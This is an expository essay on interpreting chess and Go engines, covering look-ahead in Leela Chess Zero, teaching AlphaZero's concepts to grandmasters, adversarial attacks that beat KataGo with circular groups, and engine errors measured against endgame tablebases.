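Researchers can test whether a network uses a piece of information by altering that information and seeing whether the output changes. Jenner and colleagues did this with Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Leela's network has a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could alter the activations for one square at a time.

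They used a method called activation patching. They started with a puzzle that has one winning move and made an altered copy, for instance by adding or removing a piece, so that Leela would no longer favor that move. They ran the network on both, then ran it on the original again, this time replacing the activations for a single square at one layer with those from the altered copy. The more the probability of the winning move fell, the more the network depended on what it had stored at that square.

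In one of the puzzles, White sacrifices a knight, Black has to take it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to another square. The rook's destination already affects the network's choice of first move. Across all the puzzles, patching the square of the player's second move at layer 10 reduced the odds of the correct first move, on average, by enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Leaving aside the square of the first move and the square where the position was altered, patching the most sensitive other square would have lowered it only to about 37%.

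Jenner and colleagues also found one route this information takes. One attention head, a part of the network that passes information between squares, often carries it from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. They cut this link by setting one of about 1.5 million numbers to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this did at least as much damage as lowering a probability from 50% to 18%.

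The puzzles were far from typical positions. Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version didn't. Look-ahead may play a much smaller part in ordinary positions, where a good general impression is often enough. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares alternatives.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied look-ahead using 609 puzzles that had two about equally good solutions. Disrupting the square of a later move in one solution often made the network more likely to choose the other, as expected if it compares the two. Cruz also found faint traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both sides' moves. The effects varied greatly with the geometry of the puzzle, and Cruz could not determine whether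 the network plans or has learned very elaborate patterns.

The network can look ahead correctly and still not play the winning move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) repeated Jenner's tests on 8,648 of the puzzles mentioned earlier, in which the middle layers find the winning move but the network outputs a safer one. The look-ahead was intact, and a probe could still read the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move it played.

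To explain this, Sandmann and colleagues returned to Stockfish 8's concepts. They calculated how the moves favored at each layer would change king safety and threats, and found that the late layers' moves shifted toward safety. When they changed the activations at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more but failed 129 it had solved before. So a human concept can describe something that changes the network's moves, but this does not show that the network stores the concept as Stockfish defines it.

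In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) went beyond single squares and broke down the computation of a whole Leela network into features, using relatives of the sparse autoencoder. They suppressed features one by one to see which affected a move. In one position, White could give checkmate immediately, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and another check 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced the checkmate's low probability to features that overweighted a pawn's defensive role.

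Researchers checked what some of the features meant by writing a chess rule for each and measuring how often the two agreed. A feature for the opponent's knights matched its rule perfectly. Another feature represented squares from which the opponent's queen threatens mate. When it was active, its rule held 67% of the time, but it was active in only 10% of the cases the rule covered. The simplest concepts therefore match features in the network closely, while the tactical ones that players care about match only roughly.

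### Why the search finds only what people know

The networks of AlphaZero and Leela contain much of the information a chess player would look for in a position, even though AlphaZero learned without human games. The interventions on Leela show that some of this information affects its moves. This gives people reason to hope they can understand such engines at least partly in human terms.

But a probe needs a label for every position it is trained on. McGrath and colleagues could look for king safety because Stockfish's programmers had already written down how to calculate it. No program or commentary can supply labels for a concept that no one has ever had. Jenner's method has a similar limit, since it requires puzzles whose solutions are already known.

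The probes' errors could reveal knowledge that people lack, but those McGrath and colleagues examined had an explanation that any programmer of chess engines would recognize. They looked at the positions in which their prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all twelve where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can leave out a half-finished exchange because its search will play the exchange out, whereas AlphaZero's network has to account for some of it in advance.

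"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" also used a method that needs no labels. It split the activations at each layer into 36 recurring patterns, 720 in all. One pattern showed how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, but most of those in the later layers remain unexplained. Some may be ideas that no chess player has had, while others may be familiar concepts spread over several patterns, or artifacts of choosing to look for exactly 36. Further inspection may not distinguish these cases, because people recognize a pattern by matching it to something they know. A better test would be to have a strong player study one of the patterns and see whether they then choose better moves.

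## Teaching grandmasters new concepts from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach four chess grandmasters new concepts from AlphaZero. They searched its network for concepts without deciding in advance what to look for, kept the ones that seemed useful and new, and had the grandmasters study examples. All four then chose AlphaZero's moves more often than before. A preprint came out in 2023, and PNAS published a revised version in 2025.

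Schut and colleagues write M for the knowledge encoded in a machine and H for human knowledge. The overlap, M∩H, includes knowledge such as the value of a rook, and M−H is the knowledge encoded only in the machine. McGrath and colleagues could find only knowledge in M∩H because their probes depended on labels from people. To find knowledge in M−H, Schut and colleagues took their labels from AlphaZero's search.

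### Finding a concept vector

"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" defines a concept as a unit of knowledge. It is knowledge if it helps with some task, and a unit if it contains nothing irrelevant. For example, someone who has the concept of a beak can point out the beak on a bird they have never seen.

They also assume, like researchers who use linear probes, that AlphaZero stores a concept as a direction in its activations. A concept vector v has one weight for each activation in a layer. For a position with activations z, the weighted sum v · z measures how strongly the concept is present.

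When AlphaZero searches a position, it settles on one line of play and rejects others that have lower value estimates or fewer visits. Schut and colleagues assume that it usually does so because some concept is more present along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. They compare whole lines because a plan in chess takes several moves to show itself. For each position, they look for the vector that solves

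minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ,ⱼ⁻ for all t ≤ T and j ≤ J.

Here zₜ⁺ stands for the activations t moves into the chosen line, and zₜ,ⱼ⁻ for those t moves into a rejected line that branches off at move j. T is the length of the lines and J is the latest branching point. The inequalities require the concept to score at least as high along the chosen line as along every rejected one. As in McGrath's probes, minimizing ‖v‖₁, the total size of the weights, sets most of them to zero. (A vector of zeros satisfies these inequalities too, so a working version has to exclude it, for example by requiring a positive margin.)

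When a plan aims to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues also ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero had rated about equally, since its choice between them could be arbitrary. They used several rejected lines for each position to reduce the chance that one vector would mix unrelated ideas.

They first tried the method on concepts that people had already labeled. According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess site Lichess, these included the presence of certain pieces, Stockfish's concepts and particular openings. The method found good vectors for these concepts from fairly little data.

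To find new concepts, researchers compared two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart and took positions from its games in which the two preferred different moves. The weaker version was already a very strong player, so the stronger one had probably learned late in training whatever it understood better in those positions.

To choose which layers to search, Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and calculated the rank of the activations at several layers. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. If one activation is always twice another, the two count as one direction. The researchers chose layers 19 and 23. At layer 19, AlphaZero's games had a rank of 8,269 and the human games 7,857, out of a possible 16,384. At layer 23, in the part of the network that proposes moves,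 the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. For the raw board positions they were 728 and 730, so the difference appeared only after the network processed the positions.

"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" reports that AlphaZero's internal representations have a higher rank for positions from its own games than for positions from human games. The paper takes this as evidence that AlphaZero knows things people don't, but this is a weak argument. Rank counts every independent direction equally, whether it carries a deep idea or a quirk of AlphaZero's games. AlphaZero also learned from its own games, so its network may simply distinguish more details in the kind of position it reaches itself.

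### Teachability as a test of knowledge

A single position gives far fewer inequalities than layer 19 has activations, so many different vectors can satisfy them, including some that describe only that position. To find vectors that represented reusable concepts, Schut and colleagues tested whether another network could learn from each vector.

For each vector, the researchers collected prototypes, which are positions that exemplify the concept. They ran AlphaZero's search on a large set of positions and kept those where the line it chose scored higher on the vector than a rejected line at every step. In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are attacking a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero withdraws its queen to c1 and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This gives Black time to regroup, but it is the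 only plan that keeps White's advantage.

The student was an earlier copy of AlphaZero, saved during training. Schut and colleagues chose the latest copy that agreed with the finished network on fewer than 20% of the prototypes, so the student could play chess but apparently lacked the concept. They trained it to match the finished network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on others.

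A weak player improves by studying a strong player's moves in almost any position. Schut and colleagues therefore trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these students improved much less. A student that made 50 passes through a small set of prototypes reached a level on the concept that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play training.

Training on the prototypes also improved play in random positions more than training on random positions did, so some of the improvement may have little to do with the particular concept.

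Testing whether a concept can be taught is a practical way to tell knowledge from computation. If a student network plays better in new positions without searching, it must have learned something that carries over. But the student has the same design as its teacher and shares its early training, so it may learn things from examples that a person couldn't. Its score also measures only how often it agrees with the teacher, so learning the teacher's mistakes would raise it.

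Schut and colleagues discarded 97.6% of the candidate concepts at this stage.

### Measuring novelty

The remaining concepts could still be ones that every grandmaster knows. To filter these out, Schut and colleagues took the activations from human games and from AlphaZero's games and found a set of basic directions for each, written uᵢʰ and uᵢᵃ. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from k directions of either kind. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

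min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²,

where βᵢ and γᵢ are the weights that give the best fit. The score is positive if AlphaZero's games rebuild the vector better than human games do. They used the same k on both sides, so that AlphaZero's games got no advantage from their higher rank, and accepted a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried. This removed another 27.1%. Out of every thousand candidates, 24 passed the teachability stage and 17 or 18 of those also passed this one.

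The filter compares a concept with a sample of human games, but people know more than what appears in their games. A grandmaster may understand a sacrifice but rarely get to play it, because opponents understand it too and avoid the position. The vectors also come from lines that AlphaZero found in positions from its own games, so AlphaZero's games would probably reconstruct them somewhat better than human games even if every grandmaster knew the concepts.

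Schut and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that the alternative, judging novelty from a description, is unreliable. Nearly any chess idea sounds familiar when described, because the description uses words for known ideas, such as a sacrifice or a long-term weakness. The concept can still be new in how it applies to a particular arrangement of pieces. They are right about descriptions, but their measure doesn't show whether anyone already knew the concept. Better evidence is that the grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in only a quarter of the puzzles before the lesson.

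### The lesson and the scores

The four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to the article on Lichess. All four have held world championship titles and rank in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players. Kramnik had already spent a lot of time with AlphaZero's games for McGrath's study. Schut and colleagues keep the individual results anonymous, so readers can't tell whether this helped him.

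Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. In the first phase, they chose a move in four puzzles for each concept and wrote down their thinking. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Schut and colleagues randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases. They never told the grandmasters what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

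A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, but according to the preprint by Schut and colleagues, the right move with the wrong reasoning counted as a failure. This rule guards against lucky guesses, but someone has to judge the reasoning, and with so few puzzles, a single judgment can affect the results a lot.

In the preprint, the first grandmaster scored 0% before the lesson and 42% after it, the second 33% and 58%, the third 25% and 42%, and the fourth 38% and 44%. With four puzzles per concept, a grandmaster with three concepts attempted 12 puzzles in each phase, and one with four concepts attempted 16. The percentages fit these totals. For example, 42% is 5 out of 12, and 38% and 44% are 6 and 7 out of 16.

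| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson | Gain in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 1 |

The fourth grandmaster's improvement from 38% to 44% therefore came from solving one more puzzle. The counts in the PNAS version match this table, except that the fourth grandmaster's last score is given as 7 out of 15. That would be 47%, but the gain printed next to it is still 6%, which fits 7 out of 16. Either way, the four grandmasters together solved 13 puzzles before the lesson and 24 after it, and almost half of the gain came from one person.

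### A bishop's detour

One concept appears in a puzzle about White's ninth move. The grandmaster played 9.Be3, which puts a bishop on a good central square and is the move most strong players would make. AlphaZero played 9.Bg5, two squares further along the same diagonal. Black can attack the bishop by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then goes back to e3. The position is now the same as after 9.Be3, with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

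Having Black's pawn on h6 helps AlphaZero because it makes a queen sacrifice work a few moves later. After an exchange of knights in the center, White's queen captures a pawn on d4. Black moves a knight to g4, opening a bishop's attack on the queen. White takes the knight, lets the bishop take the queen, and then takes the bishop. White has given up a queen, usually valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. White is still better because the pawn on h6 leaves the black king exposed, but would be lost if the pawn were on h7.

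Grandmasters know that a threat can provoke a weakness, and they are familiar with queen sacrifices, though these are rare. The new idea seems to be provoking a weakness to prepare a queen sacrifice in a quiet opening position, where the benefit is a long-term advantage rather than checkmate.

In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero plays the quiet move 21.Qd2. In one continuation it later gives up the pawn on b4, in front of its own king, to open lines on that side of the board. The grandmaster also missed this, and after seeing the solution called the queen move useful because it stopped a knight move and protected a pawn, but thought that playing for b4 was "not natural".

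This grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends, often by improving the placement of one's pieces. They admit it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common.

To understand AlphaZero's concept better, Schut and colleagues graphed how it relates to concepts that people have labeled. The graph linked it to recapturing and to space, the room a player has for maneuvering pieces. One link with space was positive and another was negative. They explain the positive link by saying that the plan gains space, and the negative one by saying that space is easier to gain when a player has little of it. They could have explained almost any combination of signs in this way, so the graph doesn't explain much.

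### A concept that did not get across

The preprint also describes a concept the grandmasters didn't learn: giving up material to gain space. The general idea is again an old one, and players call such moves positional sacrifices. It is hard to judge how much space is worth a pawn or a piece in a given position. A few solved examples may not teach this, because the benefit comes slowly and depends on many details of the position. In the bishop puzzle, by contrast, a player can see that everything depends on a single pawn.

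But the scores for individual concepts are too noisy to show which ones the grandmasters learned. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Each concept was tested with only four puzzles before the lesson and four after. If the lesson had raised the chance of solving a puzzle from 25% to 50% for every concept, which is close to the overall change, four or five of the 13 would still typically show no improvement by chance, and the actual number was five.

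Chance could also explain some of the successes. A player with a constant 25% chance of solving each puzzle would go from solving none out of four to solving at least two out of four about 8% of the time. Across 13 concepts, this would happen about once on average without any learning.

### Learning, practice and luck

The overall improvement is harder to explain by chance. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Their standard error of 0.12 would put this far beyond chance, but the true value must be at least about 0.32. The changes are whole numbers of puzzles and add up to 11 over the 13 concepts, with eight rises, three ties and two falls. The standard error is smallest if five of the rises are two puzzles, three are one puzzle, and both falls are one puzzle.

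The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which still suggests some improvement. A cruder test uses only the ten concepts on which the score changed. The score rose on eight of them, and if rises and falls were equally likely, it would rise on eight or more about 5% of the time.

The grandmasters could improve without learning these particular concepts. In the second phase they saw a dozen or more puzzles in which AlphaZero's move was usually strange. Anyone who noticed this could do better in the third phase by distrusting the natural move and spending more time on odd ones. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level look for unusual ideas all the time and should be hard to influence in this way. That may be true in games, but one of the four had just got all 12 puzzles wrong, and even a world champion benefits from knowing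 what kind of answer to expect in a puzzle.

A control group could have shown whether the grandmasters learned the specific concepts they were taught. Its members would have studied AlphaZero's solutions for one set of concepts and then solved puzzles for another. If they had improved just as much, the lesson would have taught them about AlphaZero's general style or the format of the test. Schut and colleagues made a similar comparison with the student networks by training some of them on random positions. But world champions are hard to recruit, and these had time for only 36 to 48 puzzles each, including repeats, so the researchers chose to use that time to cover more concepts.

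The grandmasters also solved different puzzles before and after the lesson, because they would have remembered the solutions to repeated ones. Splitting the puzzles at random makes the comparison fair on average, but with only four in each phase, one phase can easily end up with the harder ones. One fix would be to give half of the players the two sets in the opposite order.

The grandmasters' scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, which is not quite the same as good play. A position can have two good moves, and a player who picks the one AlphaZero didn't gets no credit. AlphaZero is so much stronger than any person that its move is usually at least as good, and the preprint describes checks on its evaluations. Comparing the grandmasters' moves with a different engine's would be more convincing, because a player who had merely picked up AlphaZero's habits would not score better on that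 comparison.

Anyone can now make that comparison for the puzzles, because Schut and colleagues have published them. They have not released the grandmasters' individual answers or AlphaZero's code and games, which belong to the company. Outsiders can therefore try the same lesson on other players, but they can't repeat the search for concepts in the same network.

In the PNAS version, Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would take a larger study. This is fair, because one would expect these results if grandmasters can learn from AlphaZero's concepts, but also if they had got used to its puzzles.

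### Knowing an idea and calculating it

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises a different objection. Grandmasters often know the idea behind a move but don't play it because they miss a critical reply in the variations. They may also see several ideas and misjudge which is best. If so, their failures on the puzzles before the lesson show that AlphaZero calculates better, not that it has concepts they lack.

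The bishop puzzle fits this objection well. Once the grandmaster has thought of provoking the pawn move, the hard part is seeing five moves ahead that White can sacrifice the queen, and that this works only with the pawn on h6. The article also gives a simpler reason for the bishop's detour. If White plays 9.Be3 at once, Black can exchange knights and prepare to advance the f-pawn, with a good position. This advance is weaker with the other pawn on h6, so a grandmaster could choose 9.Bg5 without considering a queen sacrifice.

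*Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) makes a related point about engines in general. An engine's evaluation assumes that the player will follow up with a precise sequence of best moves, which is too long for most people to find. A weaker player gains little from copying 9.Bg5 if they then retreat the queen at the critical moment.

The student networks are some evidence against this objection. They chose moves without search, and after studying the prototypes they chose better ones in positions they had not seen. So part of what AlphaZero works out by searching can become a habit that needs no search. This doesn't show that the same thing happened to the grandmasters. Researchers could test that by giving them only a few seconds per puzzle before and after the lesson, which leaves little time to calculate. They could also tell the grandmasters the idea in advance.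 If the grandmasters then solved the puzzles without a lesson, they had probably lacked the idea rather than the ability to calculate it.

Schut and colleagues also suggest improving the lessons by letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. The four grandmasters saw why AlphaZero's move worked, but couldn't use AlphaZero to find out what was wrong with theirs. Go players already learn from KataGo by trying moves against it.

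### Successors

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, ran a much larger experiment that did have a control group. They paid 1,155 people to choose ten moves through a small network of points, where each link added to or subtracted from their score. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. People tend to avoid such losses, and hardly anyone finds this strategy alone.

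The researchers divided the participants into 30 populations of five generations each. From the second generation on, each person used the previous generation's scores to choose a player from it, then watched and copied that player's moves. In half the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were programs that had learned the task by trial and error.

In the populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 populations with machines, people learned it from the programs, and in nine of them people still used it in the last generation. The networks were different every time, so nobody could succeed by memorizing moves. In each generation that learned from others, about 30% to 50% of the people in the populations with machines also described the strategy in writing, although the programs had given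 them only moves to copy.

This is good evidence that people can learn a machine's strategy from examples alone, as the grandmasters had to. But that strategy can be stated in one sentence, and nobody has stated the concept behind 9.Bg5 so briefly. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery spreads only if people can see that it works better. Their participants saw the scores, but a grandmaster studying a line that ends with a small advantage has to analyze the final position or trust AlphaZero's evaluation of it.

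In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues used a version of the method for finding concepts to look for six familiar ones, such as control of the center, in a chess network with 270 million parameters that plays without search. In the early layers, the vectors detected well-defined concepts with 80% to 85% accuracy, but this fell to 50% to 65% by layer 15 of 18. If human concepts fade toward the end of a network, the late layers are a sensible place to look for new ones, as Schut and colleagues did. But the familiar concepts may still be there in a form that these methods can't detect.

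Lomasov and colleagues also tested the vectors on Chess960, a variant in which the pieces on the back row start in random places. Vectors fitted to positions from ordinary chess detected a well-placed knight 84% of the time in ordinary chess and 72% of the time in Chess960. A concept vector may therefore partly describe the kinds of positions in which the concept usually appears. Schut and colleagues would not have noticed this, because they chose their prototypes with the same vectors they were testing.

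A concept in words would be easier to teach than a direction among 16,384 numbers. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had language models propose motifs, each a short program that checks whether something is true of a position. Like Schut and colleagues, they compared what follows a good move with what follows a weaker one, and they tested each motif on positions the model hadn't seen. Some of these positions came from lines that begin with the good move but lose the advantage later. A motif based on an accidental detail, such as a pawn that happens to be on d6, usually fails on these positions.

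When Press and Golubev asked eight language models directly for motifs that explained a move, the average scores were between 3% and 17%. Scores rose to between 17% and 30% when the models first collected motifs that were more common in winning positions than in losing ones, and the program then picked those that fitted the move. Fifteen titled players compared the two kinds of explanation and preferred the second in 60% of 232 choices, though the margin of error includes an even split.

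Many of the motifs these models found are familiar, such as having more material or a pair of bishops, and so belong to M∩H. Some are odd enough that they may fall outside it. One counts only the pieces on 16 squares in the middle of the board, and another compares how many of each side's legal moves risk losing the piece that moves. Press and Golubev asked the titled players which explanations they preferred, but not whether they chose better moves after reading them. There are enough titled players, unlike world champions, to test this by having half of them study the odd motifs and the other half study familiar ones.

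## Positions that superhuman engines misjudge

Schut and colleagues counted a grandmaster's answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. This scoring works as long as the engine is right, and engines like AlphaZero hardly ever lose to people. But an engine can win thousands of games and still misjudge a kind of position that rarely comes up. Researchers have found such positions in Go by training an opponent to look for them, and in chess by comparing engines with exact solutions.

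### Circular groups in Go

A Go player can't capture a group of stones that encloses two separate empty points, because the player can't fill both at once. To save a group without two such points, its owner may have to capture some of the surrounding stones before the opponent captures the group.

KataGo misjudges capturing races when its own group forms a closed ring. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website with the recorded games, describes one example. The opponent first builds a sizable group in the center, and KataGo surrounds it. The opponent then surrounds KataGo's ring from the outside, so the ring has enemy stones on both sides and is running out of adjacent empty points. A person can count those points and rescue the ring in time, but KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late and loses so many stones that it loses the game.

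In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues found this weakness by training a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary learned much as AlphaZero does, but it played a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary first played early versions of KataGo that did no searching, then stronger ones as it improved.

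The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which lost the game under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained another adversary, which learned to capture rings. It also beat KataGo without the added rule:

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
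| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than any person, and 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Search helps because a line that reaches the capture shows that the ring is lost. But the same network that misjudges the ring also guides the search, so the search may not reach the capture.

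By the Elo formula, a score of 97.3% would put the adversary about 620 points above KataGo. Yet *Human games*, another page of the project's website, reports that Tony Wang, a researcher on the project and a Go novice, beat the adversary convincingly. No set of Elo ratings can fit these results, because under the formula a player who beats a stronger opponent should also beat a weaker one.

In a typical loss, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

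Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a co-author of the study, learned the attack from the adversary's game records and then used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. (Shin Jinseo received two in his match against KataGo.)

People have since used the attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and other strong engines. The adversary itself did much worse against engines it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, partly because its search still predicted the replies KataGo would make. Pelrine had learned an idea that worked against all of these engines, so on this one question people understand something that the engines misjudge.

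### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers started to train it on these positions by beginning about 0.08% of its self-play games with a ring already under attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network that used only 32 visits per move. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it then won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. It still won by capturing rings, in a slightly different way.

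KataGo's creator David Wu (lightvector) explained in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* why the repair was slow. The network had improved mostly in positions a few moves before the capture. It first had to learn that those positions were lost, then that the positions leading to them were lost, and so on backwards. An attacker could therefore still win by making the capture inevitable much earlier.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses, including KataGo's own defensive training, the amount of which had more than doubled by then. A new adversary won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. At 65,536 visits it won 27%, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research group FAR.AI. After KataGo's developers added positions from this attack to the training, another adversary used a larger ring and won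 56% of its games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't involve rings. The attack leads KataGo to give away two stones where it would need to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The adversary using this attack beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits, but did less well when KataGo searched more deeply. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

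For the second defense, the researchers trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. The final KataGo network beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds, but the last adversary still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The researchers then trained a new adversary that had not played the intermediate networks, using less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended network. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defense did make attacks harder.

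The third defense was a different kind of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, whose layers mostly combine information from neighboring points. Its developer had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails for large groups. A transformer, the design behind most language models, can directly combine information from distant points. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play Go about as well as the best people, and an adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again with rings. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

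The results leave self-play as a likely cause. In self-play, both sides misjudge the same positions. If neither side detects that the ring can be captured, the ring usually survives, and the network learns from the final result that rings are safe.

Nobody seems to have published a test of the ring attack on KataGo's 2026 networks, so it isn't clear whether the weakness persists late in the year. KataGo's training log lists strong new networks from March and April but contains nothing about circular groups. KataGo adopted transformers in the summer, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Tseng's transformer also lost to the ring attack, however, so the new design alone is no reason to think the problem is gone.

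### Building a chess tablebase

A capture proves that KataGo was wrong about a ring of stones. Most errors are harder to confirm, because nobody knows the correct result of an ordinary middlegame position in Go or chess. Endgame tablebases, however, list the exact result for chess positions with few pieces.

A program builds a tablebase by working backwards from checkmate. It lists every legal arrangement of a given set of pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. Then it labels the positions as follows:

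1. Every checkmate is a loss for the player to move, at distance d = 0.
2. If a player can move to a position that is lost for the opponent, the player's position is a win. Its distance is 1 plus the smallest d among those lost positions, since the winner takes the quickest route.
3. If every legal move leads to a position that the opponent wins, the position is a loss. Its distance is 1 plus the largest d among those positions, since the loser holds out as long as possible.
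4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until it finds no new wins or losses. All the remaining positions are draws.

Captures and pawn promotions lead to positions with different pieces, so the program solves those endings first. The calculation doesn't use any opinions about chess.

The number of positions makes large tablebases difficult to store. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) reports that seven-piece tablebases of the time needed more than a hundred terabytes. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, by revoof, later announced the first free version, which Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man had completed. Anyone can now look up a seven-piece position on the chess site Lichess.

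### How often chess engines change the result

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared Leela Chess Zero with tablebases for nine endings with three or four pieces, including the kings. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a slower win did not count as one. They tested about 20.7 million positions, each of which allowed at least one mistake.

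They tested both a strong network and one from very early in training, with and without search. Adding up their results for the nine endings gives these totals:

| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 2,062,448 (10%) | 171,949 (0.8%) |
| Strong | 47,586 (0.23%) | 714 (0.003%) |

The strong network made a mistake in about one position in 435 on its own, and in about one in 29,000 with a short search. More than half of the 714 mistakes that remained with search came from endings in which each side had a king and a pawn. With three pieces on the board, the strong network made no mistakes when it could search.

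Search sometimes needed thousands of simulations to find a winning move. In one position, two king moves won and a third only drew. Both the network and the search ranked the drawing move first, and the search switched to a winning move only after about 12,000 simulations. In another, the network ranked a winning pawn move first, but the search ranked a drawing king move first until it had run more than 2,000 simulations.

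*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared the two engines on a larger set of endings, including a 1% sample of positions from six five-piece endings. Without search, Stockfish's network made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela's in 1.32% and 1.07%. In four endings where the two engines had differed most, searching 400 nodes greatly reduced both engines' mistakes, and Leela still made fewer.

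These rates probably overstate how often the engines make mistakes. Sadmine and colleagues set both engines to a rating of 2850, the highest setting available for Stockfish but far below either engine's full strength. Stockfish also relies on a small, fast network and a very deep search, so testing it without search removes most of its strength.

Stockfish's network failed to win 2,388 of about 932,000 winning positions with a queen and rook against a single pawn. In 87% of these failures, Black's pawn was under attack, and a person would normally have taken it.

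A tablebase contains every legal arrangement of the pieces, including many that rarely occur in real games. Leela learned from games, so it may have seen few positions like the ones it gets wrong. Haque and colleagues grouped queen-against-rook positions by distance to checkmate and found that Leela made more mistakes at distances with fewer positions, which fits this explanation.

### Solved endings in Go

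Go has no tablebases, because the board fills up with stones instead of emptying. But near the end of a game, secure stones sometimes divide the contested points into small separate areas. An exact solver can then analyze each area on its own and combine the results to find the best move on the whole board.

*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used such a solver to test KataGo on 22 difficult problems from a book on the mathematics of Go. White is to move in every problem and wins by half a point with perfect play. KataGo's strong network found a winning move 58% of the time without search and 74% of the time with 100 visits. Its results improved and then got worse as the search increased to 102,400 visits.

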